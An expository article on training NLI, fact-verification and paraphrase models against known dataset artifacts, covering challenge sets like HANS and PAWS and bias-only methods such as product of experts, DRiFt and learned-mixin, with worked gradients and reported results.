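# Training language models against known dataset artifacts with a bias-only model

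## Before 2019: classifiers that succeed without reading the whole input

A dataset artifact is a surface pattern in labelled data that predicts the label but is not part of the task. For example, in many collections of sentence pairs, the word "not" in the second sentence makes "contradiction" a good guess, whatever the first sentence is about. A language model trained on such data can score well by learning the pattern, then fail on text where the pattern no longer holds. Since 2019, researchers have developed methods to prevent this by training the model intended for use (the main model) against a bias-only model, which is deliberately limited to the known artifact and little else. They developed these methods in response to a series of findings about natural language inference, fact verification and paraphrase detection.

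### The tasks and the people who wrote the data

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is labeled entailment because it follows from the premise. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it may or may not be true. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because it cannot be true of the same scene.

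These sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave to about 2,500 crowd workers. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The old caption became the premise, and each new caption became a hypothesis, labeled according to which of the three the worker had been asked to write. The corpus, SNLI, has 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more workers each chose a label, and the majority agreed with the original writer 91% of the time, so the labels are mostly right and mislabeling does not explain the artifacts.

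Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used much the same procedure to build MNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides, government reports and fiction. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

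Workers who have to write three sentences for caption after caption fall back on habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found traces of these habits by computing which words occur with each label more often than expected by chance. In SNLI, the words most typical of entailment include "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal", general terms that a writer can substitute for "beach", "guitar" or "dog". Words typical of contradiction include "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat". A sleeping person contradicts nearly any activity, and "cat" is probably common because so many of the photographs show dogs. Neutral hypotheses tend to add an adjective or a purpose. They are also longer, with a median of nine words and punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. The example with the running dogs contains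 "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that it primed the workers. Yet no single word is frequent, and even "sleeping" appears in only about 3% of SNLI's contradictions, so the artifact is a loose collection of habits that can't be removed by striking out a few words.

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to do either. The standard dataset, FEVER, pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and its annotators wrote false claims by altering existing ones. Paraphrase detection is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The usual training data is Quora Question Pairs, which contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, each labeled as duplicate or not.

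### Accuracy from part of the input

A simple way to check a dataset for artifacts is to remove a part of the input that the task requires and see whether a classifier still beats the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, fine-tuned BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large body of text, on the hypotheses alone. It reached 61.8% on SNLI, where the majority baseline is 34.2%, and 52.5% on MNLI, where it is 35.4%. Gururangan and colleagues had reached 67.0% and 53.9% with fastText, a much simpler classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs. The accuracy evidently depends on the classifier and its training. Each result is a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels, so the higher figure for SNLI is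 more informative.

FEVER has the same weakness. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on claims without evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for a majority baseline, and was only about 8 points below a leading system that did have the evidence. BERT could judge some claims from facts it learned in pretraining, which included Wikipedia, so Schuster and colleagues also trained a simpler claim-only classifier, once with pretrained word vectors and once with random ones. The accuracies were 57.3% and 54.1%, so knowledge stored in the word vectors explains little of the result. The wording of the claims explains more, since 83% of the training claims that contain "did not" are labeled "refutes".

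Hypotheses written by language models have the same problem as those written by crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own evaluation data and 88% on hypotheses from GPT-4.

### Word overlap

Some artifacts lie in the relation between the premise and the hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only model cannot detect them. For example, when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, entailment is a good guess. Gururangan and colleagues found this complete overlap in 8.8% of SNLI's entailment pairs and 0.2% of its other pairs, seemingly because crowd workers made many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise.

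McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched the MNLI training data for pairs with complete overlap and found 2,158 that fit the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation and the hypothesis has none, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the one about overlap.

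He et al. built a classifier from the words the premise and hypothesis share, the words only the hypothesis has, the proportion of overlap, the presence of negation and the difference in length. It got 76.7% on SNLI and 65.4% on MNLI with no access to word order. Not all of that accuracy comes from artifacts, because a sentence's meaning depends largely on which words it contains. Quora Question Pairs is just as skewed. In about 1,000 of its pairs, both questions contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those pairs are paraphrases.

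### Challenge sets

Ordinary test data comes from the same workers as the training data and contains the same artifacts. Using these artifacts raises a model's in-distribution accuracy, so that accuracy cannot reveal whether the model relies on them. Between 2018 and 2019, several groups built challenge sets on which a model fails if it relies on a particular artifact.

Gururangan and colleagues made "hard" subsets of SNLI and MNLI to test whether models rely on give-away wording in the hypothesis. They ran their hypothesis-only classifier over the test data and kept the examples it got wrong. This usually removes contradictions that contain "nobody" and is likely to keep entailed hypotheses with the same word. The method takes little work, but it does not guarantee data free of artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing all contradictions with the word "no" leaves the word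 mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a new artifact, this time as evidence against contradiction.

HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, tests for word overlap and consists of 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. It covers three versions of the shortcut:

- Lexical overlap: the premise supposedly entails anything made of its own words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
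- Subsequence: the premise supposedly entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the premise supposedly entails any complete phrase within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

Each version has five templates for pairs in which the hypothesis follows from the premise and five for pairs in which it does not, with 1,000 pairs per template. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore gets exactly half of HANS right. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample, and three linguists scored 97%. The workers were about equally accurate on both kinds of pair, which is evidence against people using the same shortcut.

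FEVER-Symmetric, a set of 956 claim-evidence pairs, tests whether a model relies on give-away wording in the claim. Schuster and colleagues started from existing pairs. In one, the claim is that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and the evidence refutes it by saying that he belonged to a Los Angeles street gang. They then wrote a second pair by hand, with the same label but the facts reversed. Its claim is that Williams moved from Cuba to California at 15, and its evidence is that he was born in Havana and never left the country. Pairing each claim with the other's evidence gives two more pairs, in which the evidence supports the claim. Every claim now occurs once with each label, so a model that reads only the claim can do no better than chance.

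Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS* to test whether paraphrase detectors rely on word overlap. They tagged the words of a sentence by part of speech and type of name, then put the same words back into the sequence of tags in a different order, keeping the version that a language model rated most natural. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York". Swapping produces mostly non-paraphrases, so for sentences from Wikipedia they added paraphrases by translating into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

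The table shows how BERT performs on each set after ordinary training. The sets' creators reported these figures, except those for the hard subsets, which come from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019).

| Challenge set | Artifact | Accuracy on ordinary test data | Accuracy on the challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | wording of the hypothesis | 90.5% | 80.5% |
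| MNLI-hard (mismatched) | wording of the hypothesis | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| HANS | word overlap | 84% (MNLI) | 95–99% where the hypothesis follows, 4–16% where it does not |
| FEVER-Symmetric | wording of the claim | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| PAWS (Quora part) | word overlap | 90.5% | 33.5% |

In the Quora part of PAWS, 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would be about as accurate as BERT, which scored 33.5%.

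BERT can learn these distinctions. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%, and about 12,000 training pairs from PAWS raised its accuracy on PAWS from 33.5% to 85.0%. But this approach requires someone to write or generate counterexamples for each artifact, and the new data can introduce new artifacts. These drawbacks led to interest in changing the training procedure instead of the data.

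### Logits, softmax, cross-entropy and the gradient

For each input a classifier computes one score per label, the logit z(k). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp z(k) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label y:

L = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σⱼ exp z(j)

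Differentiating with respect to a logit gives a very simple expression:

∂L/∂z(k) = p(k) − t(k)

where the target t(k) is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the target, and training moves each logit in the opposite direction. Suppose the logits for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 1, 0 and 2. The probabilities are then 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If contradiction is correct, the loss is 0.41 and the gradient is 0.24, 0.09 and −0.33, so the step lowers the first two logits and raises the third.

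This formula also shows why an artifact can keep a model from learning the task. Once the word "not" alone brings the probability of contradiction to 0.99, the gradient on the correct logit is only −0.01, and the example contributes almost nothing to learning to compare the two sentences. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which the premise and hypothesis are single letters, a or b, and the premise entails the hypothesis when the letters match. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also has the letter c at the end. The ordinary model learned to look for the c and failed on test data without it. The methods that came after August 2019 use a bias-only model to change the probability, the target, or the example's weight in the total loss.

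### Erasing the hypothesis from the encoding

An earlier remedy, which Belinkov and colleagues published in mid-2019, went after the model's internal representation. Their starting point is that no hypothesis-only artifact can help a model predict the premise P from the hypothesis H and the label y. By Bayes' rule,

log p(P | y, H) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H)

Treating the middle term as a constant leaves the ordinary objective minus a penalty for being able to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. They applied this objective to InferSent, which encodes the premise and hypothesis separately and passes both encodings to a classifier. They estimated the penalty in two ways.

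The adversarial-classifier variant trains an additional classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis encoding. The classifier's own parameters follow the normal gradient, but the gradient's sign is flipped before it reaches the hypothesis encoder, so the encoder changes to make the classifier worse. The swapped-premise variant needs no additional classifier. It substitutes a random premise in a fraction of the training pairs, keeps the original label, and again reverses the gradient into the hypothesis encoder. This penalizes the model for predicting the original label when the premise is useless. However, a neutral pair may well stay neutral with a random premise, in which case the model is penalized for a correct answer.

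On the toy data both variants reached perfect accuracy at strong enough settings. On real data the adversarial classifier improved accuracy on 9 of 12 target test sets after training on SNLI, mostly by less than two points. On SNLI-hard, where a model free of hypothesis artifacts ought to gain, both variants lost ground. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, comparing with their own InferSent baseline of 68.9%, put the losses at 2.6 points for the adversarial classifier and 13.3 points for swapped premises. (Against the original baseline of 68.0% they are 1.75 and 12.42.)

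The erasure was also incomplete. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019), Belinkov and colleagues froze the hypothesis encoder after adversarial training and fitted a fresh classifier to its output. With the adversarial-classifier variant, the fresh classifier did nearly as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model, so the encoder's output still contained the information even though the adversary had failed to use it during training. A fresh classifier reached 63.3% even on an encoder with random weights, probably because the pretrained word vectors, which training left unchanged, carry much of the artifact by themselves. Training with swapped premises removed more, but ordinary accuracy on the SNLI test set fell from 84.2% to 78.3%. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) made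 the check stricter. Its method, *ensemble adversarial training*, trains the encoder against several adversaries at once, then trains 20 new classifiers to relearn the artifact and counts the best of them.

Belinkov and colleagues suggested that accuracy may fall on SNLI-hard because the subset still contains artifacts, and reported a reviewer's alternative explanation that the encoding loses information in general. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues argue for the second explanation, because the features a hypothesis-only model uses can include information that the task needs. For example, the word "sleeping" in a hypothesis is a strong cue for contradiction, but it is also what makes the hypothesis false when the dog in the premise is running. An encoder that has lost the word cannot correctly classify such a pair by comparing the two sentences. The size of the accuracy drop with swapped premises,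 the variant that erased the most, fits this explanation but does not rule out the other. He and colleagues conclude that the words should stay in the representation, since only their relation to the label is at fault.

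## August 2019: product of experts and fitting the residual

In August 2019, He and colleagues proposed leaving the model's representation alone and changing its loss. They called their method DRiFt, for "debias by residual fitting". At about the same time, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, proposed the same procedure under the name "bias product". It has three steps:

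1. Train a bias-only model on the ordinary training data, using only the features that carry the artifact, such as the hypothesis without the premise. Then freeze its parameters.
2. For each training example, multiply the bias-only model's probability for each label by the main model's probability for that label, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. Compute the cross-entropy loss on this product and update only the main model.
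3. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

The bias-only model already gives contradiction a high probability when the hypothesis contains "not", so the loss falls very little if the main model learns the same pattern. It falls much more if the main model learns to classify the pairs that the bias-only model gets wrong.

The procedure needs no examples from a challenge set, but someone has to identify the artifact beforehand. According to He and colleagues, this is unavoidable because no one can tell from the training data alone which patterns will stop working later. Rough knowledge can be enough, though. Using a hypothesis-only model, for example, assumes only that the artifact is somewhere in the hypothesis.

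Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues published another version the same year. They train both models at once and keep the bias-only model's loss from changing any parameters the two models share. For a dataset with several known artifacts, they multiply in the predictions of several bias-only models.

### Multiplying probabilities and adding logits

The product of experts comes from Hinton's *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002). Probabilistic models are usually combined by averaging, but an average cannot be sharper than the models that go into it. Hinton multiplied their probabilities instead, so that an outcome is probable only if no model, or "expert", gives it a very low probability. For sentences, one expert could penalize tenses that don't agree, and another could penalize subjects and verbs that don't agree. Each expert can leave other errors unpenalized,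 as long as the experts don't all miss the same ones.

Hinton's experts assign probabilities to the data itself, so rescaling their product requires a sum over every possible image or sentence. Most of the paper is about a training method that gets around this sum. In natural language inference the experts assign probabilities to labels, and the sum has three terms. With p(k) for the main model's probability of label k and b(k) for the bias-only model's, the product is

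q(k) = p(k) b(k) / Σⱼ p(j) b(j)

Another difference is that Hinton trained all the experts together and used all of them afterwards. He found that experts which had first specialized separately were far more likely to get stuck in poor solutions. The method here deliberately specializes the bias-only model first and does not use it after training.

He and colleagues write the same objective as a sum. If the main model's logits are z(k) and the bias-only model's are s(k), then p(k) is proportional to exp z(k) and b(k) to exp s(k). Their product is proportional to exp(z(k) + s(k)), so

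q = softmax(z + s)

The name "residual fitting" comes from regression, where one can fit a simple model, subtract its predictions from the targets and fit a second model to the remainder, called the residual. Similarly, in DRiFt, the main model learns what has to be added to the bias-only model's logits to get the right label. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats Clark and colleagues' formulation and He and colleagues' formulation as one objective. The first starts from probabilities and the second from exponentiated logits, but the rescaling removes the difference.

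He and colleagues also rearrange the loss to compare it with ordinary training:

−log q(y) = −log p(y) + log Σₖ p(k) b(k) − log b(y)

The last term does not depend on the main model. The other terms are the ordinary cross-entropy and a penalty that is large when both models put most of their probability on the same label. The penalty does not depend on which label is correct. If the bias-only model is uniform, the sum is 1/3 whatever the main model predicts, so the penalty has no effect.

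### What the main model converges to

The penalty could discourage the main model from following the artifact without leading it to anything useful. Clark and colleagues give a probabilistic argument that it should lead to the task. Split the input into the artifact a and the remaining content r, and assume that the two are independent given the label. Among contradictions, for example, the presence of "not" must carry no information about the rest of the pair. Then

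P(y | a, r) ∝ P(y | r) P(a | y, r) (Bayes' rule)

= P(y | r) P(a | y) (independence)

∝ P(y | r) P(y | a) / P(y) (Bayes' rule again)

The aim is to model P(y | r), the probability of the label given everything except the artifact. Training such a model directly would require removing the artifact from each sentence pair without changing its meaning, which is usually impossible. Instead, the bias-only model estimates P(y | a), and its product with the main model is trained to match P(y | a, r). The main model therefore has to supply P(y | r), apart from the factor P(y).

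More generally, the cross-entropy is lowest when the product equals the true probabilities P(y | x) for the whole input x. As Xiong and colleagues show, the best possible main model is therefore

p*(y | x) = [P(y | x) / b(y)] / Σₖ [P(k | x) / b(k)]

which means dividing the true probabilities by the bias-only model's and rescaling.

For example, suppose the three labels are equally common and the hypothesis contains a "not". Based on the remaining content, the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Based on the "not" alone, they are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Multiplying the two sets and rescaling gives 0.14, 0.05 and 0.82, so a perfect model of the training distribution would answer "contradiction" and would usually be right on data from the same source. Dividing the combined probabilities by those for the "not" and rescaling brings back 0.60, 0.20 and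 0.20, so the main model answers "entailment". Because the two answers can differ, the method can lower in-distribution accuracy.

The independence assumption is often too strong, and its failures led Clark and colleagues to the learned-mixin method in September 2019. The derivation also has a gap, because the product that the method uses omits the class prior, P(y). This makes no difference when the labels are equally common, as in MNLI, but otherwise the main model converges to P(y | r) / P(y), which underrates the common labels. Clark and colleagues ignore the prior because their classes are balanced, because the bias-only model cannot easily learn a prior, or, for questions about images, because they want the prior gone. For their experiments on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, they gave entailment and non-entailment equal total weight so that the bias-only model would not learn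 that two thirds of MNLI pairs are non-entailment.

In some applications, the goal is only to remove the class prior. If the bias-only model ignores the input and always outputs the class frequencies, the product becomes logit adjustment, a known remedy for datasets in which a few classes have most of the examples. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) describes this method and argues for estimating the prior from a trained model's predictions, because the prior the model has effectively learned can differ from the raw frequencies.

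### The gradient

The bias-only model's logits are fixed during the main model's training, so the gradient has the same form as in ordinary training, with the product's probability in place of the main model's:

∂L/∂z(k) = q(k) − t(k)

where the target t(k) is again 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others.

In the earlier example of a hypothesis with "not", the bias-only model gives contradiction 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each. At the start of training, the main model gives each label 1/3, so the product equals the bias-only model's prediction. The table gives the gradient on each of the main model's logits. A negative number means the training step raises the logit.

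| Correct label | Training | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | ordinary | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Contradiction | product | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Entailment | ordinary | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Entailment | product | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

If the correct label is contradiction, the size of the gradient on its logit falls from 0.67 to 0.10. If the correct label is entailment, the size of the gradient on the entailment logit rises from 0.67 to 0.95, and the size of the gradient that lowers the contradiction logit rises from 0.33 to 0.90.

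These two changes cancel out the artifact's influence. Suppose 100 training pairs have this kind of hypothesis and 90 of them are contradictions, matching the bias-only model's probability of 0.90. In ordinary training, the 90 contradictions raise the contradiction logit by 60 units in total and the other 10 pairs lower it by about 3, so the model quickly learns to associate "not" with contradiction. With the product, the 90 contradictions raise the logit by 90 × 0.10 = 9 and the other 10 pairs lower it by 10 × 0.90 = 9. These amounts cancel only because the 0.90 is accurate, and when they do, only differences in the remaining content of the pairs can move the main model.

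If the main model has already picked up the artifact, training reduces its reliance on it. Suppose the main model also gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 on these pairs. The product is then 0.994, so the 90 contradictions raise the logit by only about 0.6 in total, while the other 10 pairs lower it by 9.9. This is what He and colleagues mean when they say that the method "unlearns" the artifact.

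One way to check for this effect is to count how often the main model and the bias-only model give the same answer. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that on SNLI this agreement fell from 49.85% with ordinary training to 45.00% with the product, while accuracy went from 89.30% to 89.10%. The bias-only model, which sees only the hypothesis, is right 45.8% of the time, so a model that was always right would agree with it that often. The excess agreement was therefore small with ordinary training, and the product removed it.

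Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues derive an equivalent gradient and write that it shrinks only when both models are capturing the artifact. That condition is too narrow, since the table shows the gradient on a contradiction shrinking from 0.67 to 0.10 while the main model is still uniform. The gradient would shrink in the same way if the main model were learning to compare the two sentences properly, because the loss depends on the two models' probabilities and not on how the main model computes its own.

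The size of the effect depends on how confident the bias-only model is:

- If it gives the correct label a probability of 1, the product does too. The gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example.
- If it is uniform, the product equals the main model's prediction, and the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.
- If it is nearly certain of a wrong label, the gradient on the correct logit is close to −1 until the main model becomes confident enough to outweigh it.

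*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) finds the same three cases for a classifier with two labels, using a weak model in place of one built around a known artifact. Its analysis of MNLI confirms that the weak model is certain and wrong on some examples, which are the ones that push the main model away from the artifact.

Clark and colleagues point out that the shrinking gradients in effect leave the main model with less training data, because it hardly needs to solve the examples that the bias-only model already solves. They would prefer a method that makes the main model solve these examples in some other way, but suspect this would require controlling how the model handles individual examples. The shrinking gradients also made He and colleagues' main models converge slowly, so the researchers trained BERT for 8 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 4, and their smaller models for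 80 instead of 30.

### Planting the label in the hypothesis

To test DRiFt on an artifact of known strength, He et al. planted one in SNLI. They put a label and the word "and" in front of every hypothesis, for example "contradiction and". In the training data, the planted label was correct with a set probability, the cheating rate, and was otherwise random. In the test data it was always random, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

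The bias-only model was a hypothesis-only BERT. He et al. chose it over a model that saw only the planted label because they wanted to imitate the usual situation, in which researchers suspect that something is wrong with the hypotheses but don't know exactly what. They trained three main models: BERT; ESIM, a recurrent network that reads each sentence in order and aligns its words with those of the other sentence; and the decomposable attention model, which also aligns words but ignores their order.

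With ordinary training, all three models lost little accuracy when the artifact was mild. Their accuracy fell substantially once the cheating rate passed 0.6, and at 0.9 it was about 20 points lower than after training without planted labels. BERT lost slightly less than the others. With DRiFt, the largest loss was about 5 points. A random label is correct a third of the time, so at a cheating rate of 0.9 the planted label is wrong in only about 7% of the training pairs, or about 37,000 of SNLI's 549,367. That was evidently enough for DRiFt to learn from.

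To investigate the remaining loss of accuracy, He and colleagues deleted the pairs in which they had deliberately planted the true label and trained normally on the rest. The remaining pairs had only random labels planted in them, but accuracy still fell at high cheating rates, probably because few pairs were left. Deletion still gave higher accuracy than DRiFt, which He and colleagues attribute to the choice of bias-only model. A hypothesis-only model also learns information that is useful for the task, and the main model cannot fully learn what the bias-only model already covers. Outside such an experiment, nobody can delete exactly the right pairs, because a planted true label looks the same as a random label that happens to be correct.

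At a cheating rate of 1, both ordinary training and DRiFt do no better than random guessing. Every planted label in the training data is correct, so nothing in ordinary training distinguishes the artifact from the task, and the artifact is much easier to learn. With DRiFt, the bias-only model predicts every training example perfectly, so the main model's gradient is always zero. In the formula for the optimum, the true probability and the bias-only probability of each wrong label are both zero, so the division is undefined. He et al. conclude that an artifact this strong and universal calls for more information, such as new data. The method needs at least some examples in which the artifact points to the wrong label.

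### Word overlap and HANS

To study a real artifact, word overlap, He and colleagues trained on MNLI and tested on HANS. The bias-only model was their classifier with hand-crafted features for overlap and negation.

The table gives an F1 score for each class, with entailment first and non-entailment second. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For entailment, precision is the share of the model's "entailment" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of actual entailments that it finds. Half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 66.7 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment. Random guessing scores about 50 for each.

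| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap features only | 66.7 / 0.0 | 66.7 / 0.0 | 66.7 / 0.0 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 67.2 / 7.8 | 66.7 / 0.4 | 68.1 / 11.9 |
| BERT, DRiFt | 77.4 / 70.9 | 71.2 / 41.2 | 75.8 / 61.0 |

The bias-only model answers "entailment" every time, so it has learned the shortcut that HANS tests for. BERT does nearly the same after ordinary training. DRiFt raises BERT's F1 scores for both classes on all three parts of HANS. The classes are equally large, so accuracy can be calculated from the two F1 scores. It rises from about 52% to 75% on lexical overlap, from 50% to 61% on subsequences and from 53% to 70% on constituents. BERT must therefore have learned something about when overlap is misleading, though subsequence pairs remain hard for it.

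The other two main models show why scores on both classes matter. With DRiFt, the decomposable attention model's score for non-entailment rises from less than 1 on every part to 27.1, 44.9 and 48.3, but its score for entailment falls. Its accuracy works out at about 49%, 55% and 52%, close to chance, because it mostly answers "entailment" less often. This is unsurprising, since the model ignores word order and cannot distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor". ESIM can use word order, but its accuracy is only 48%, 55% and 58%. He and colleagues suspect that BERT does better because it was pretrained on large amounts of text. Removing the artifact from the training signal seems to help only if the main model can learn something else in its place.

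DRiFt helped much less on the stress tests, another collection of challenge sets. One test adds the irrelevant phrase "true is true" to MNLI pairs, which lowers the proportion of overlapping words, and another adds "false is not true", which introduces a negation. After ordinary training, BERT had an F1 for entailment of 19.2 on the overlap test and 2.4 on the negation test. DRiFt with the hand-crafted features gave 15.0 and 4.3, even though those features include both overlap and negation. The best results with any bias-only model were 27.5 and 17.9. He and colleagues point out that the added phrases also make the sentences unusual in other ways, and a bias-only model for overlap or negation cannot correct for that.

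### Deleting the examples that the bias-only model solves

A simpler way to deal with examples that fit the artifact is to delete every training example the bias-only model gets right and train on the rest as usual. Gururangan and colleagues advised against this in 2018, partly because it can create a reversed artifact, as with the word "no", and partly because easy examples also teach real inferences. A hypothesis containing "animal" may be easy to classify as entailment, but the model still has to learn from some example that a dog is an animal. They thought the problem was the proportions in which examples occur, not any individual example, so it would be better to balance the artifacts across the labels than to eliminate them.

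He et al. tried deletion as a baseline, and the results support the first warning. When the bias-only model used the hand-crafted features, BERT's F1 for non-entailment rose to between 66.0 and 67.3 on the three parts of HANS, while its F1 for entailment fell to 10.0, 4.7 and 9.1. BERT had switched from nearly always answering "entailment" to nearly always answering "non-entailment", and its accuracy stayed at 50 to 52%.

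The 100 pairs with "not" in the hypothesis show how this happens. The bias-only model answers "contradiction" for all of them and is right on 90 of them. Deleting those 90 leaves 10 pairs, none of which is a contradiction, so "not" becomes perfect evidence against contradiction. The product keeps all 100 pairs and weakens the gradient from the 90 just enough to balance the 10. Deletion worked well in the planted-label experiment because He and colleagues removed only the pairs in which they had deliberately planted the correct label. They kept the pairs in which a random label happened to be correct, so the planted label gave no information about the true label in the remaining data.

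Deletion also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. On MNLI, BERT dropped from 84.5% to 51.7% with the hand-crafted features, a far larger loss than with DRiFt. With a bias-only model that sees the words of both sentences but not their order, ESIM got 22.2% on SNLI, where random guessing gets about 33%. A score that far below guessing means that the model has learned a pattern that is usually wrong on the test data, as one would expect from a reversed artifact. A shortage of training data could explain a drop to the level of guessing, but not one well below it.

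The reversal is less severe when the bias-only model captures less. After deletion with the hypothesis-only model, BERT still scored 71.2% on SNLI. On HANS, its F1 for non-entailment was 46.0, 36.6 and 72.2, and it did not collapse on entailment. This is better than ordinary training does on HANS, which is odd because a hypothesis-only model has no information about word overlap.

AFLite, a more careful form of deletion, avoids some of these problems and needs no knowledge of the artifact. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues studied it in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). The algorithm represents each example by the features of a pretrained network, trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data, and records how often the classifiers that did not train on an example get it right. It then deletes a batch of the most predictable examples and repeats this on the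 rest. If one round creates a reversed artifact, the next round's classifiers can learn it, and the examples that fit it may then be deleted.

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 182,000 and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on those. On the non-entailment pairs in HANS, accuracy rose from 88.4% to 94.1% for lexical overlap, from 28.2% to 46.3% for subsequences and from 21.7% to 38.5% for constituents. A random subset of the same size gave only 56.6%, 19.6% and 13.8%, so the choice of examples matters. However, they report no results for the entailment pairs, and a gain on non-entailment pairs can simply mean that the model answers "entailment" less often, as happened with the decomposable attention model.

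They also compared AFLite with a single round of deletion by one model, this time cutting SNLI to 92,000 training examples and applying the same filter to the evaluation data. RoBERTa reached 72.1% on the data left by the single round and 62.6% on the data left by AFLite, which suggests that repeated rounds remove more of what makes the labels predictable. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% on the original data to 77.8% on the AFLite data. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are easy for legitimate reasons, the other danger Gururangan and colleagues had warned about.

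## September 2019: learned-mixin, which learns when to trust the bias-only model

The argument for the product assumes that the artifact and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding a token to the start and end of every hypothesis in MNLI. In 80% of the training pairs, the start token named a label, which was correct 90% of the time, and the end token was "0". In the other 20%, the start token was random and the end token was "1". The start token was the artifact, and the end token indicated whether it was reliable. The bias-only model received only the start token, while the main model received the whole pair.

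When a pair ends in "1", the start token carries no information about the label, so a model that ignores this token should give the label the token names a probability of 33% on average. After training with the product, the main model gave that label 22.5%, so it had become anticorrelated with the artifact. The end token indicated when the bias-only model was likely to be wrong, and the main model learned to subtract the bias-only model's contribution from its own output. This improves the product during training, but the main model keeps subtracting after the bias-only model is removed.

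The formula for the best possible main model, which divides the true probabilities by the bias-only model's, predicts this failure. Over all training pairs, the start token is right about 79% of the time, so an accurate bias-only model gives 0.79 to the label it names and 0.11 to each of the others. Consider a pair whose sentences give no clue to the label:

- If it ends in "1", the true probabilities are 1/3 each. Dividing and rescaling leaves 0.06 for the named label, far too little.
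- If it ends in "0", the true probability of the named label is 0.90. Dividing and rescaling leaves 0.55, so the main model still follows the artifact.

The bias-only model can only apply an average correction, which is too strong for one group of pairs and too weak for the other. The measured 22.5% is less extreme than 6% because most pairs contain clues, and the division changes a confident prediction less.

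### A weight for each input

The remedy that Clark and colleagues proposed, learned-mixin, lets the main model set the strength of the correction for each input x:

q = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

As before, p holds the main model's probabilities, b the bias-only model's and q the combined ones. The weight is

g(x) = softplus(w · h), where softplus(a) = log(1 + exp a)

Here h is the main model's last hidden layer, from which it computes its logits, and w is a vector learned along with the model's other parameters. The method is the plain product when g = 1, while at g = 0 the bias-only model has no influence and the main model trains on that input as usual. Values of g above 1 make the bias-only model's prediction more extreme.

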